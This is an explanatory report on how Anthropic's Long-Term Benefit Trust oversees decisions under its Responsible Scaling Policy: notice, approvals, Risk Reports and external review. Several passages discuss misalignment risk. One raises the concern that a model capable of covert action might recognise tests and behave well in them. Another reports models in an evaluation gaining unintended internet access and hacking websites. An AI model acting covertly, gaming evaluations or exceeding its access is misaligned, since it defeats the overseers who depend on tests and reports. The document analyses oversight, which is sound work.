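# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on Responsible Scaling Policy decisions

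## What are the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a small body of trustees who own no equity in the company and who elect most of its board of directors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It covers how staff assess those risks, what protections they put in place and who decides whether to go ahead. The trustees receive reports under the policy and must approve a few of the decisions it covers.

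In July 2026 Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Whether this is accurate depends on documents that the company keeps revising. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026, and it changed its voting structure for the stock-market listing that closed on November 20, 2026. The trustees' powers may have grown or shrunk since 2023, so any description of them needs a date.

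### How a company normally divides power

Stockholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), who hires the staff and runs the business. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board, but a company can write exceptions into its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains that stockholders must consent to some major transactions but that the board generally makes business decisions.

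Ordinarily, a company's CEO would decide whether to release a new AI model, and the board could step in. Stockholders who disliked the result would have to vote out the directors or sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it stressed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour the general public over stockholders, but Anthropic argued that the answer hardly matters while every way of holding directors accountable pushes them to favour stockholders' financial interests.

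### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the listing, restates that purpose.

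Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more latitude than directors of an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with the sale of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. By the same logic, Anthropic's board can hold back a profitable model on safety grounds without breaching its duties to investors.

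The statute does much less to make directors use that latitude. They owe no duty to members of the public who have an interest in the stated benefit. An informed and disinterested decision about the balance satisfies their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. It is hard to think of a plausible release decision that would fail that test. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

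Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Before the listing, the minimum was 2%, worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. It is now $2 million, or roughly 24,100 shares at the November offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Many more investors could therefore sue, but they would face the same lenient standard.

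Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, measured against objectives and standards that its board sets. Anthropic has gone further with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat annually and which closes with commentary from the trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The statute permits directors to accept that cost but leaves the choice to them.

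### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for creating the trust. It argued that PBC status legally allowed directors to put the public ahead of profit but left them answerable to the same people as before. Its reasoning rested on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who never agreed to it. Someone harmed by a misused model, for example, cannot bargain with Anthropic over price and terms as a customer can. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be unusually large and thought laws and social norms had not caught up. It therefore wanted some of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

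The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's first major funding documents, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the interval to rework the legal design. In 2023, at the close of a later funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. This stock gives the trust the power to elect and remove certain directors and entitles the trustees to notice of some actions that could significantly alter the company. The amendment also gave the new investors their own board seat.

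The trust is a purpose trust, an unusual legal form that has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust holds the Class T stock, and its aim, like the company's own, is to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of those it affects.

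The trust has no beneficiaries who could hold the trustees to that aim, so someone else must be able to. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trust, gives this role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. They do not list the general public among the enforcers. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the design, so they know it well but are not neutral about it.

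Anthropic phased in the trust's power. Morley and colleagues described a five-member board on which the trustees would first elect one director, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic wanted time to correct the course of what it called an experiment. It also thought that a young company works best with few parties involved, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. Because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic also let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The trust has since gained its planned majority of seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong from shortly before the listing, loops (2026) counted four of the seven seats as the trust's, one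 of them vacant.

Anthropic meant the trustees to influence the incentives of the company's leaders. Leaders who answered to the trustees would have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, even if a rival might get to market sooner. Anthropic expected the board to make the major decisions and the trust to stay out of daily business and ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was therefore a check on people rather than on particular decisions, but Anthropic has since used the RSP to give the trustees a say in some particular decisions too.

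### What the Responsible Scaling Policy is for

Anthropic first issued the RSP in September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic" refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. The company tracks several capabilities that could lead there:

- A model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, or stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones.
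- AI systems with wide access and some autonomy might carry out sabotage, most plausibly inside the AI companies that rely on them.
- Models might automate the work of whole teams of top researchers, including research on AI itself, and so bring on the other dangers very quickly.

The policy is voluntary. Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and can change it. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff, oversees its implementation day to day, proposes changes, settles questions of interpretation and receives reports of possible breaches. The RSO and the CEO together make most decisions under the policy, including whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for training or releasing models. The board approves changes to the policy and gets quarterly updates on reported breaches.

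Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed what those two people decide about. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and in version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Staff made the case for a model in a Capability Report, on what it could do, and a Safeguards Report, on whether its protections were adequate. Anthropic later decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It also argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers its models together and explains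 whether their benefits justify their risks. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

This makes it more important who decides. An outsider can check whether the required controls are in place, but whether benefits justify risks is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept the same Risk Report. The fewer fixed rules the policy contains, the more its value depends on the people who apply it and those who can correct them.

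### Four degrees of involvement

The trustees' role in these decisions varies a great deal, and describing the trust as "overseeing" safety doesn't show how. This report uses four terms to distinguish the roles. The examples come from version 3.4 of the RSP, except the last, which comes from the October 2026 filing.

| Degree | What the trustees can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being notified | Learn what others have decided or plan to do | The CEO and RSO send them each Risk Report after approving it |
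| Being consulted | Give a view that the deciders are free to reject | The board approves changes to the RSP "in consultation with" them |
| Having to approve | Stop a step by withholding consent | Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of outside experts to review a Risk Report |
| Electing those who decide | Choose and remove directors, who then use their own judgement | The trust elects the Class T directors, a majority of the board |

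Approval is the only one of the four that lets the trustees stop something themselves, and it covers only what the policy names. The most important case is marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger beyond the risks other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, approval from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough.

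The trustees' power to elect directors covers far more decisions than their role under the RSP, but it is much less direct. A board majority can in principle overrule the CEO on anything within the board's authority, including matters on which the RSP gives the trustees no say. However, the directors cast those votes, and a Class T director has the same legal duties as any other director, including the duty to consider stockholders' interests, and may disagree with the trustees who elected them.

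### What a check requires

Suppose the CEO and the RSO decide to release a model that the trustees would think too dangerous if they knew all the facts. The trustees could check that decision only if they learned of the danger while someone could still act on it. Finding out after the release could only help prevent later mistakes.

Once the trustees knew about a decision, they would also need the power to change it, through either a right to refuse consent or a board that is ready to step in. Without that power, they could only try persuasion or protest in public.

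The trustees would also need to be independent of the people making the decision. Owning no shares removes one motive for going along with them, but trustees could still be influenced by friendship, gratitude for their appointment or reliance on the company for information. Even independent trustees would have to be willing to act. Holding back a leading model could cost Anthropic a great deal of money and give an advantage to a competitor the trustees trust less, so a conscientious trustee might decide that releasing it was the lesser evil.

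Finally, the refusal would have to stand. If executives, directors or stockholders could rewrite the rule, replace the trustees or take away their powers, they could end a veto whenever they chose. The listing has made it harder to judge whether they could. A company owned by the co-founders now holds Class F stock, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not in the election of Class T directors.

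Timely information, power to act, independence, willingness to act and protection from being overruled vary in how easy they are to observe. Documents can establish most of what the trustees are entitled to know and to block, but only the trustees' conduct can show whether they are willing to act. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because executives who expect a refusal may drop a plan before the trustees see it. A trust that has never blocked a plan could therefore be a strong check or no check at all.

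## What do the trustees learn about a model's risks, and when?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has not had to give the trustees its main risk assessment until the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The previous version of the policy required Anthropic to give the trustees the equivalent documents before going ahead. The trustees have since gained other sources of information, most importantly regular briefings, but nearly everything they are entitled to know comes from Anthropic's management.

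### Before February 2026: notice before release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, required the company to test a model thoroughly if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its performance gain was equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if it had six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Staff then tested how close the model came to certain dangerous abilities and wrote a Capability Report with the results and a recommendation on whether to deploy the model.

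The CEO and the RSO decided whether the Capability Report showed that the model fell safely short of a threshold. If it did not, staff also had to write a Safeguards Report on the model's protections, and the CEO and the RSO decided whether those were good enough. Colleagues and outside experts commented on both kinds of report, but mostly to improve later ones. Anthropic expected the CEO and the RSO to seek comments before a decision only when the issue was high-stakes.

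If they chose to proceed, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward", along with the report, the internal feedback and any external feedback. The policy set no minimum notice, so an email the evening before a release would have complied. If a new model was not notably more capable than the last one tested, Anthropic did not need to write a report, and the trustees had no right to hear about the model.

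When Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, the CEO and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. They had to share their plan for these measures with the board and the trust, but the policy did not specify when.

### Since February 2026: notice after approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both documents with the Risk Report, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the procedure largely intact. In-house specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff review the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments then go to the CEO and the RSO. After approving the report, they must "promptly share" it with the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

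The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first, as they did under the old policy, but Anthropic no longer has to inform the trustees before it acts. A trustee might still receive a Risk Report before a release it discusses, but Anthropic could release the model first and still comply. The exception is a decision that rests heavily on marginal risk analysis, for which the trust must approve the report.

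The new reports also arrive every three to six months rather than with each new model. Trustees used to receive a file on a particular model, along with a decision about it, but now they receive a survey of the company's models, many of which customers are already using. The survey may be more useful for judging where the company is heading, but it is less likely to alert trustees to a single bad release in time.

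Anthropic argues that the slower schedule allows more careful work. In 2024 it relaxed its three-month testing cycle because teams had been running frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. It now wants Risk Reports to meet a higher standard than its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. This is reasonable, since trustees could learn less from a rushed report on every model than from a careful one twice a year. But they can't use even an excellent report to stop a release that happened before they received it.

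Some smaller changes affect how much criticism the trustees see. External feedback no longer has to reach them, although it still goes to the CEO and the RSO. Version 3.0 also called for "separate internal reviewers", whereas version 3.4 calls only for comprehensive internal feedback and adds that Anthropic may use it to improve the report. The trustees still receive this internal feedback, which could matter a good deal because it may include objections that the drafters softened or removed in the final text.

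### What else reaches the trustees

| Information | What it covers | When it must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report and internal feedback | The risks of Anthropic's models, taken together | "Promptly" after approval |
| Briefings | Plans and developments in training, testing, protections and risk analysis | "Regularly" |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | No set date |
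| Notice under the certificate of incorporation | Certain major actions by the company or its stockholders | In advance |

The trustees appear to receive the full Risk Report. The policy entitles them to "the underlying Risk Report" and lets them judge whether the public version leaves out too much, which they could hardly do without seeing the original. Anthropic may cut material from the public version for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that it made each cut.

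Anthropic added the briefings to the policy in version 3.2, on April 29, 2026. The policy's changelog describes the change as formalizing a requirement, which suggests that some briefings were already taking place. Because the briefings cover training plans, the trustees can learn about a model long before any report on it exists, and earlier than through any other part of the policy. But the policy does not specify how often Anthropic must brief the trustees or who must do it, and it does not require a briefing before a release. A trustee who wanted to know about the next model would depend on management's candour and on asking the right questions.

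The trustees, the directors and all full-time employees get the complete version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, while the public sees a redacted one. The roadmap mostly covers work on protections, with much less about whether a particular model is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had started two ambitious research projects and finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Trustees can use such updates to tell whether the company is keeping up with its own plans, though Anthropic sets the goals and assesses its own progress.

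The right to advance notice comes from the certificate of incorporation, so it does not depend on a voluntary policy. Anthropic called the clauses "protective provisions" of the Class T stock in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. loops, who read the certificate as Anthropic had amended it shortly before October 2026, gave two examples of events that require notice: the company transferring a sufficiently capable model, and a majority of its shares changing hands. loops presumed that the notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors before such a step went ahead.

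These clauses probably do not cover an ordinary release. Someone who uses Claude through an app or API never receives the model itself, so it is hard to call that a transfer. Both examples also predate a further amendment that loops expected Anthropic to make to the certificate just before the listing.

### What goes to the board but not to the trust

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish. The board's quarterly updates must cover these reports whether or not the company has substantiated them. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. A complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach at least one director. None of these provisions mentions the trust. Version 2.2's provision for the RSO to report serious breaches to the board did not mention the trustees either.

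If an employee complains that a Risk Report left out a worrying test result, the policy does not entitle the trustees to hear of the complaint, even though they rely on that report more than anyone else does. Management might mention it in a briefing, or a Class T director might pass it on, but the policy requires neither. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not specify whether the trustees receive the results.

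### How long a model can go without a full report

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication. The report published on August 14, 2026 had a coverage date of July 15, the earliest allowed, so it did not have to cover a model that Anthropic deployed on July 16. The next report could come as late as February 14, 2027, so a full report on that model might not appear until about seven months after its deployment. If Anthropic published again after only three months, the gap would be about four months. The trustees should receive each report promptly after approval, so they might see it somewhat before the public does.

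In July 2026, Anthropic lengthened the maximum time a new model could wait before a report covered it. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover every model that was publicly deployed when the report was published, so a new model could wait no more than about six months. The company introduced the coverage date so that its staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice.

A requirement for off-cycle analyses closes much of the gap for the most powerful models. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any covered by its published risk analyses, it must publish an analysis of that model. For a model that it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. That determination could come some time after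 staff begin using the model.

Anthropic published one such analysis in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. It also admitted to errors that showed its standard of rigour would be too low for more capable future models, and concluded that it would have to speed up its work on protections. These findings were important to anyone overseeing the company, and under the regular timetable Anthropic could have waited until August to report them.

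But the off-cycle rule requires Anthropic only to publish an analysis, not to show it to the trustees first, so they could learn of a new model's risks on the day customers start using it. The rule also doesn't cover a model that Anthropic considers only slightly more capable. The briefings could fill both gaps if they are frequent and frank, and the trustees now rely largely on them to hear about a dangerous release in time.

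### What a trustee could learn from the August 2026 Risk Report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Anthropic sets out what its models can do, how they behave, what protections it has and how much risk it thinks remains. The policy also requires each Risk Report to note where protections have changed since the last report, and to look back at decisions made between reports to use important new models internally.

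A trustee could understand some of the August findings without technical training. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed a model it had no plans to release, called Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trustee could reasonably ask what the company was using Model 2 for and who was monitoring it.

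The report also disclosed a lapse in the protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as more serious than the new misalignment rating. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automated filters meant to block help with such weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the filters did not run on the contractors' chats until April 2026. The public learned of this in August, four months after the gap closed. The trustees may have heard sooner, but Anthropic has been required to brief them on protections only since the end of April 2026, and it has no deadline for reporting a particular lapse.

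It is much harder to judge whether the ratings are right. For misalignment, Anthropic divides the risk into three parts:

- misalignment that it already knows about;
- unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a wide range of situations;
- unknown misalignment that depends on context, and so could appear only in conditions that tests happen to miss.

The expected harm for each part is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm that protections would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that the total is very low, but rates it "low" to allow for uncertainty. The company is least confident about misalignment that depends on context.

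Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. Much of the case depends on the claim that current models are not good at covert action, such as reasoning towards a goal without revealing it. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The evidence comes mainly from tests, and a model that could act covertly might also recognise a test and behave well in it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he found many of the more detailed claims hard to evaluate from outside.

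A trustee without technical staff could follow the structure of this argument and see how much depends on one claim. They could also compare the report with the last one and press management on its admitted mistakes. But they would struggle to tell whether the tests had brought out the models' full abilities, or whether Anthropic had overlooked a better explanation of the results.

In its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's reviewers were specialists and had non-public material from Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published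 its findings on May 8, more than two months after the report came out. It seems unlikely that trustees working from the February report alone would have found the same weaknesses.

### Does any information bypass management?

Management supplies everything the RSP requires the trustees to receive. Executives approve the Risk Report before sending it, and the company arranges the briefings. Even the internal feedback, the most likely source of dissent, reaches the trustees through the CEO and the RSO. There is no sign that either has withheld anything, but they would be responsible for telling the trustees about any decision of their own that the trustees ought to question.

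The trustees could also learn about problems from employees. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who thought a report was misleading could therefore say so openly, within the limits of confidentiality, and the trustees would find out. However, the policy does not provide for employees to report possible breaches to the trustees, so an employee who wanted to alert them privately would have to find their own way to do it. Fewer employees are also now guaranteed the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Most may now get a lightly redacted version, because Anthropic decided that some information material to its risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely.

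The trustees can also learn about risks from outside experts who review a Risk Report. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request such a review, but they had not done so for the August report. Reviewers see an almost complete version and may publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the trust and asks for a response within 30 days, so the trustees could wait more than five weeks for a second opinion on a decision that management has already made. Anthropic hopes eventually to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

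Evaluators who work inside the company could see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) understood the evaluators to be the only part of Anthropic's proposals for pacing AI development that the company would carry out without waiting for the rest of the industry.

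The trustees can read whatever METR publishes, which will give them an account that Anthropic's executives did not write. But RSP version 3.4 predates the arrangement and does not require the evaluators to report to the trust. Having the evaluators brief the trustees directly, without management in the room, would be a significant improvement.

Such evaluators might also notice things that management has missed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, so until then even candid executives could not have told the trustees about it. In a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress welcomed Anthropic's promise to work with METR on an independent review of three incidents. They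 also asked the company to publish METR's findings in full and complained that it had been unwilling to give them information they had already requested.

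## Which safety decisions need the trustees' approval?

Under the RSP, Anthropic needs the trustees' approval only for a Risk Report in which marginal risk analysis plays a major role and for its choice of outside experts to review a Risk Report. The trustees can also order an external review or declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much, but neither step delays a release.

### The trustees' role in each decision

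The trustees have somewhat more say under Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, than they had when Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026.

| Decision | Who decides (version 3.4) | Trustees' role (version 3.4) | Trustees' role (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report, and the training and release plans that follow from it | CEO and RSO | Notified after approval | Same |
| Whether Anthropic has reached a capability threshold | Anthropic; the RSO settles questions of interpretation | None specified | Same |
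| Changes to the RSP | Board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO | Consulted | Same |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Board and trust | Must approve | Same |
| Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve | Consulted |
| External review at the trust's request | Trust | Can require it | No such power |
| Finding that a public report is "significantly redacted" | Any one of the RSO, CEO, board or trust | Can declare it alone | Same |

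Version 3.2, of April 29, 2026, gave the trustees the powers to request external review and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy updates. Anthropic didn't change the trustees' role in version 3.1, earlier that month, and added nothing to it in versions 3.3 and 3.4. So for the first nine weeks after version 3.0, only the marginal risk rule required their approval. The trustees can now get an independent opinion on whether a Risk Report is sound, but they still can't block a release on the grounds that the report is unsound.

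The RSP gives the trustees no veto over most releases, and their right to advance notice under the certificate of incorporation is not a veto either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described an opaque trust with the authority to block important decisions, which is misleading as a description of the RSP. The article appeared four days before Anthropic filed for its listing and noted that the trust's rules were not public, so it may have been referring to powers outside the RSP. Its description would be more accurate for the board, where directors elected by the trust could stop almost anything if they chose to.

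### Why the CEO and the RSO make the ordinary decisions

Anthropic does not argue for this arrangement directly in the policy, but its reasons for related changes suggest that it values flexibility. In October 2024 it decided against having the board approve safety tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. It also reviewed its first year under the policy, found some minor lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

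There are good reasons to let the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They know the models well, can act quickly, and are clearly accountable for mistakes. But both work for a company that benefits from releasing models, and the CEO also has to keep up with competitors and bring in revenue.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assessed the arrangement for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They suggested that Anthropic could require board approval for any model above a certain level of capability, which they thought would add little burden and meaningfully increase accountability. They also objected that the policy still relied largely on self-reporting and required independent review only in narrow circumstances. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to see it more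 favourably, partly because they valued the new Risk Reports and partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises Anthropic would not keep.

Williams and Freund wrote before version 3.2, which addresses part of their criticism by letting the trustees obtain an independent review of any Risk Report. Anthropic has not adopted their proposal for board sign-off, which would have helped the trust indirectly because directors elected by the trustees would have voted on each of the most capable models before its release.

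### When does a comparison with competitors need approval?

Marginal risk analysis has been part of the policy from the start. Williams and Freund trace it to a clause in the 2023 version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 made marginal risk analysis an ordinary part of Anthropic's risk assessments, subject to extra approval when an assessment relies heavily on it.

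The argument that a model adds little risk when similar ones are already available is sometimes sound. If three competitors already sell models that can help someone design a weapon, withholding a fourth may protect nobody. However, each developer can use the others as an excuse, and the total risk can keep rising even if every company is truthful in saying that it adds little. It therefore makes sense to ask people outside management whether they accept the argument.

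The policy sets two different bars. Anthropic must add a discussion of competitors to a Risk Report if it judges the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems to be high and justifies going ahead "partly" on marginal grounds. That discussion has to cover:

- how Anthropic's models and protections compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected the risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping existing models or developing more capable ones;
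- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision. Williams and Freund described approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on such an analysis, but the policy's wording is narrower. Anthropic could include the full marginal risk discussion, concede that competitors had influenced its decision, and still leave approval to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, as long as the analysis did not play a major role.

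The policy doesn't define a "major role" or say who decides whether there is one. The RSO makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so the decision would presumably fall to the RSO, who could otherwise approve the report with the CEO and without the trustees. A sensible test would be whether the two of them would still go ahead if they ignored the competitors. The trustees might apply that test and reach a different answer, but they would ordinarily see the report only after the CEO and the RSO had approved it.

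Discussing marginal risk is evidently not enough to trigger the rule. According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 Risk Report considered both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk given other developers' models. Anthropic rated the absolute risk of misalignment as low, so it could reasonably say that its decision on misalignment did not depend on marginal risk. The rule will matter more as models become more dangerous and Anthropic finds it harder to defend a release on absolute risk alone.

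### What would happen if the trustees refused?

The rule requires "explicit approval", so Anthropic could not treat silence as consent. It also sets no deadline, so the trustees could ask for an external review and wait for the results before answering, which is the strongest position they have under the RSP.

The policy does not specify what happens if the trustees refuse approval, but the natural reading is that Anthropic may not go ahead on the basis of that report. It could improve its protections, wait, or give up the plan. It could also write a new report defending the decision on absolute grounds, which the CEO and the RSO could approve alone. The refusal would have served its purpose if Anthropic had strengthened its protections in the meantime. Changing only the argument would evade the rule, but the RSO would again be the one to interpret it.

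The effect of a refusal on a model that customers already use is even less clear. When discussing competitors, Anthropic has to weigh the benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models", which suggests that a decision to keep a model available can count as a decision to move forward. On that reading, the trustees could withhold approval for keeping the model on sale. But the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw the model, or to restrict it while the trustees decide. Anthropic could argue that a refusal stops only new releases.

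Releases between Risk Reports are another weak point. The approval rule mentions only Risk Reports, not the off-cycle analyses that Anthropic publishes for significantly more capable models. On a strict reading, Anthropic could release a model on marginal grounds, publish an analysis, and seek the trustees' approval months later, when the next full report is ready. On a more generous reading, the rule covers any decision that depends on marginal grounds, so Anthropic must prepare a Risk Report first. The text supports the strict reading more directly, although the generous one better fits the rule's purpose.

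The policy provides no remedy for a breach of the rule, and nobody outside Anthropic has an obvious way to enforce it. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it might skip the trustees' approval without breaking any law. The annual outside review of compliance could reveal a skipped approval. Employees can also report a suspected breach or, since February 2026, ask about one informally. If the trustees refused approval and the CEO went ahead anyway, their best recourse would probably be the directors they elect, who could tell the CEO to respect the refusal.

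### The same model in two different reports

Suppose Anthropic wants to release a new model in 2027. Its staff find that the model could help a well-funded team design a biological weapon, and that Anthropic's filters would block most but not all attempts. Two competitors already sell models with similar abilities and weaker filters. The staff include the new model in the next Risk Report.

In one version of the report, Anthropic argues that the filters make the absolute risk low, and mentions the competitors only in passing. The CEO and the RSO approve the report, release the model and send the report to the trustees. The trustees think the filters are too weak and request an external review, which Anthropic has to arrange. Over a month later, the reviewers agree with the trustees. This makes the trustees' case much stronger, but the model has been on sale the whole time and they still can't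 veto its release.

In another version, the staff concede in their report that models like this one pose a high risk across the industry, but argue that one more would make little difference. The CEO and the RSO can't approve this report on their own. The board approves it, but the trustees want an external review before they decide. The reviewers conclude that competitors' models are much less useful to weapons designers than Anthropic had assumed. The trustees therefore refuse to approve the report, and Anthropic can't release the model on the basis of it.

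The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but only the more candid report gives the trustees a veto. This gives management a reason to describe absolute risk as low. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic saw a similar problem in its old policy, under which admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. Anthropic replaced that policy partly to remove the temptation to deny that a model had reached a threshold.

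The current policy does include some useful protections. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. External reviewers and the employees who read the full report can object if it understates the danger. These protections work through criticism and don't transfer the decision to the trustees.

### What can the trustees do with external review?

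External review is required, even if the trust does not request it, when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

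The trustees can make the finding about redactions without anyone else's agreement, but they can't declare a model highly capable. Before April 2026, they therefore couldn't force a review of a report on less capable models, however much Anthropic had redacted. They can now request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic has to carry it out, so the finding about redactions is much less important than it was. The review may be public or private, and the policy doesn't say who chooses.

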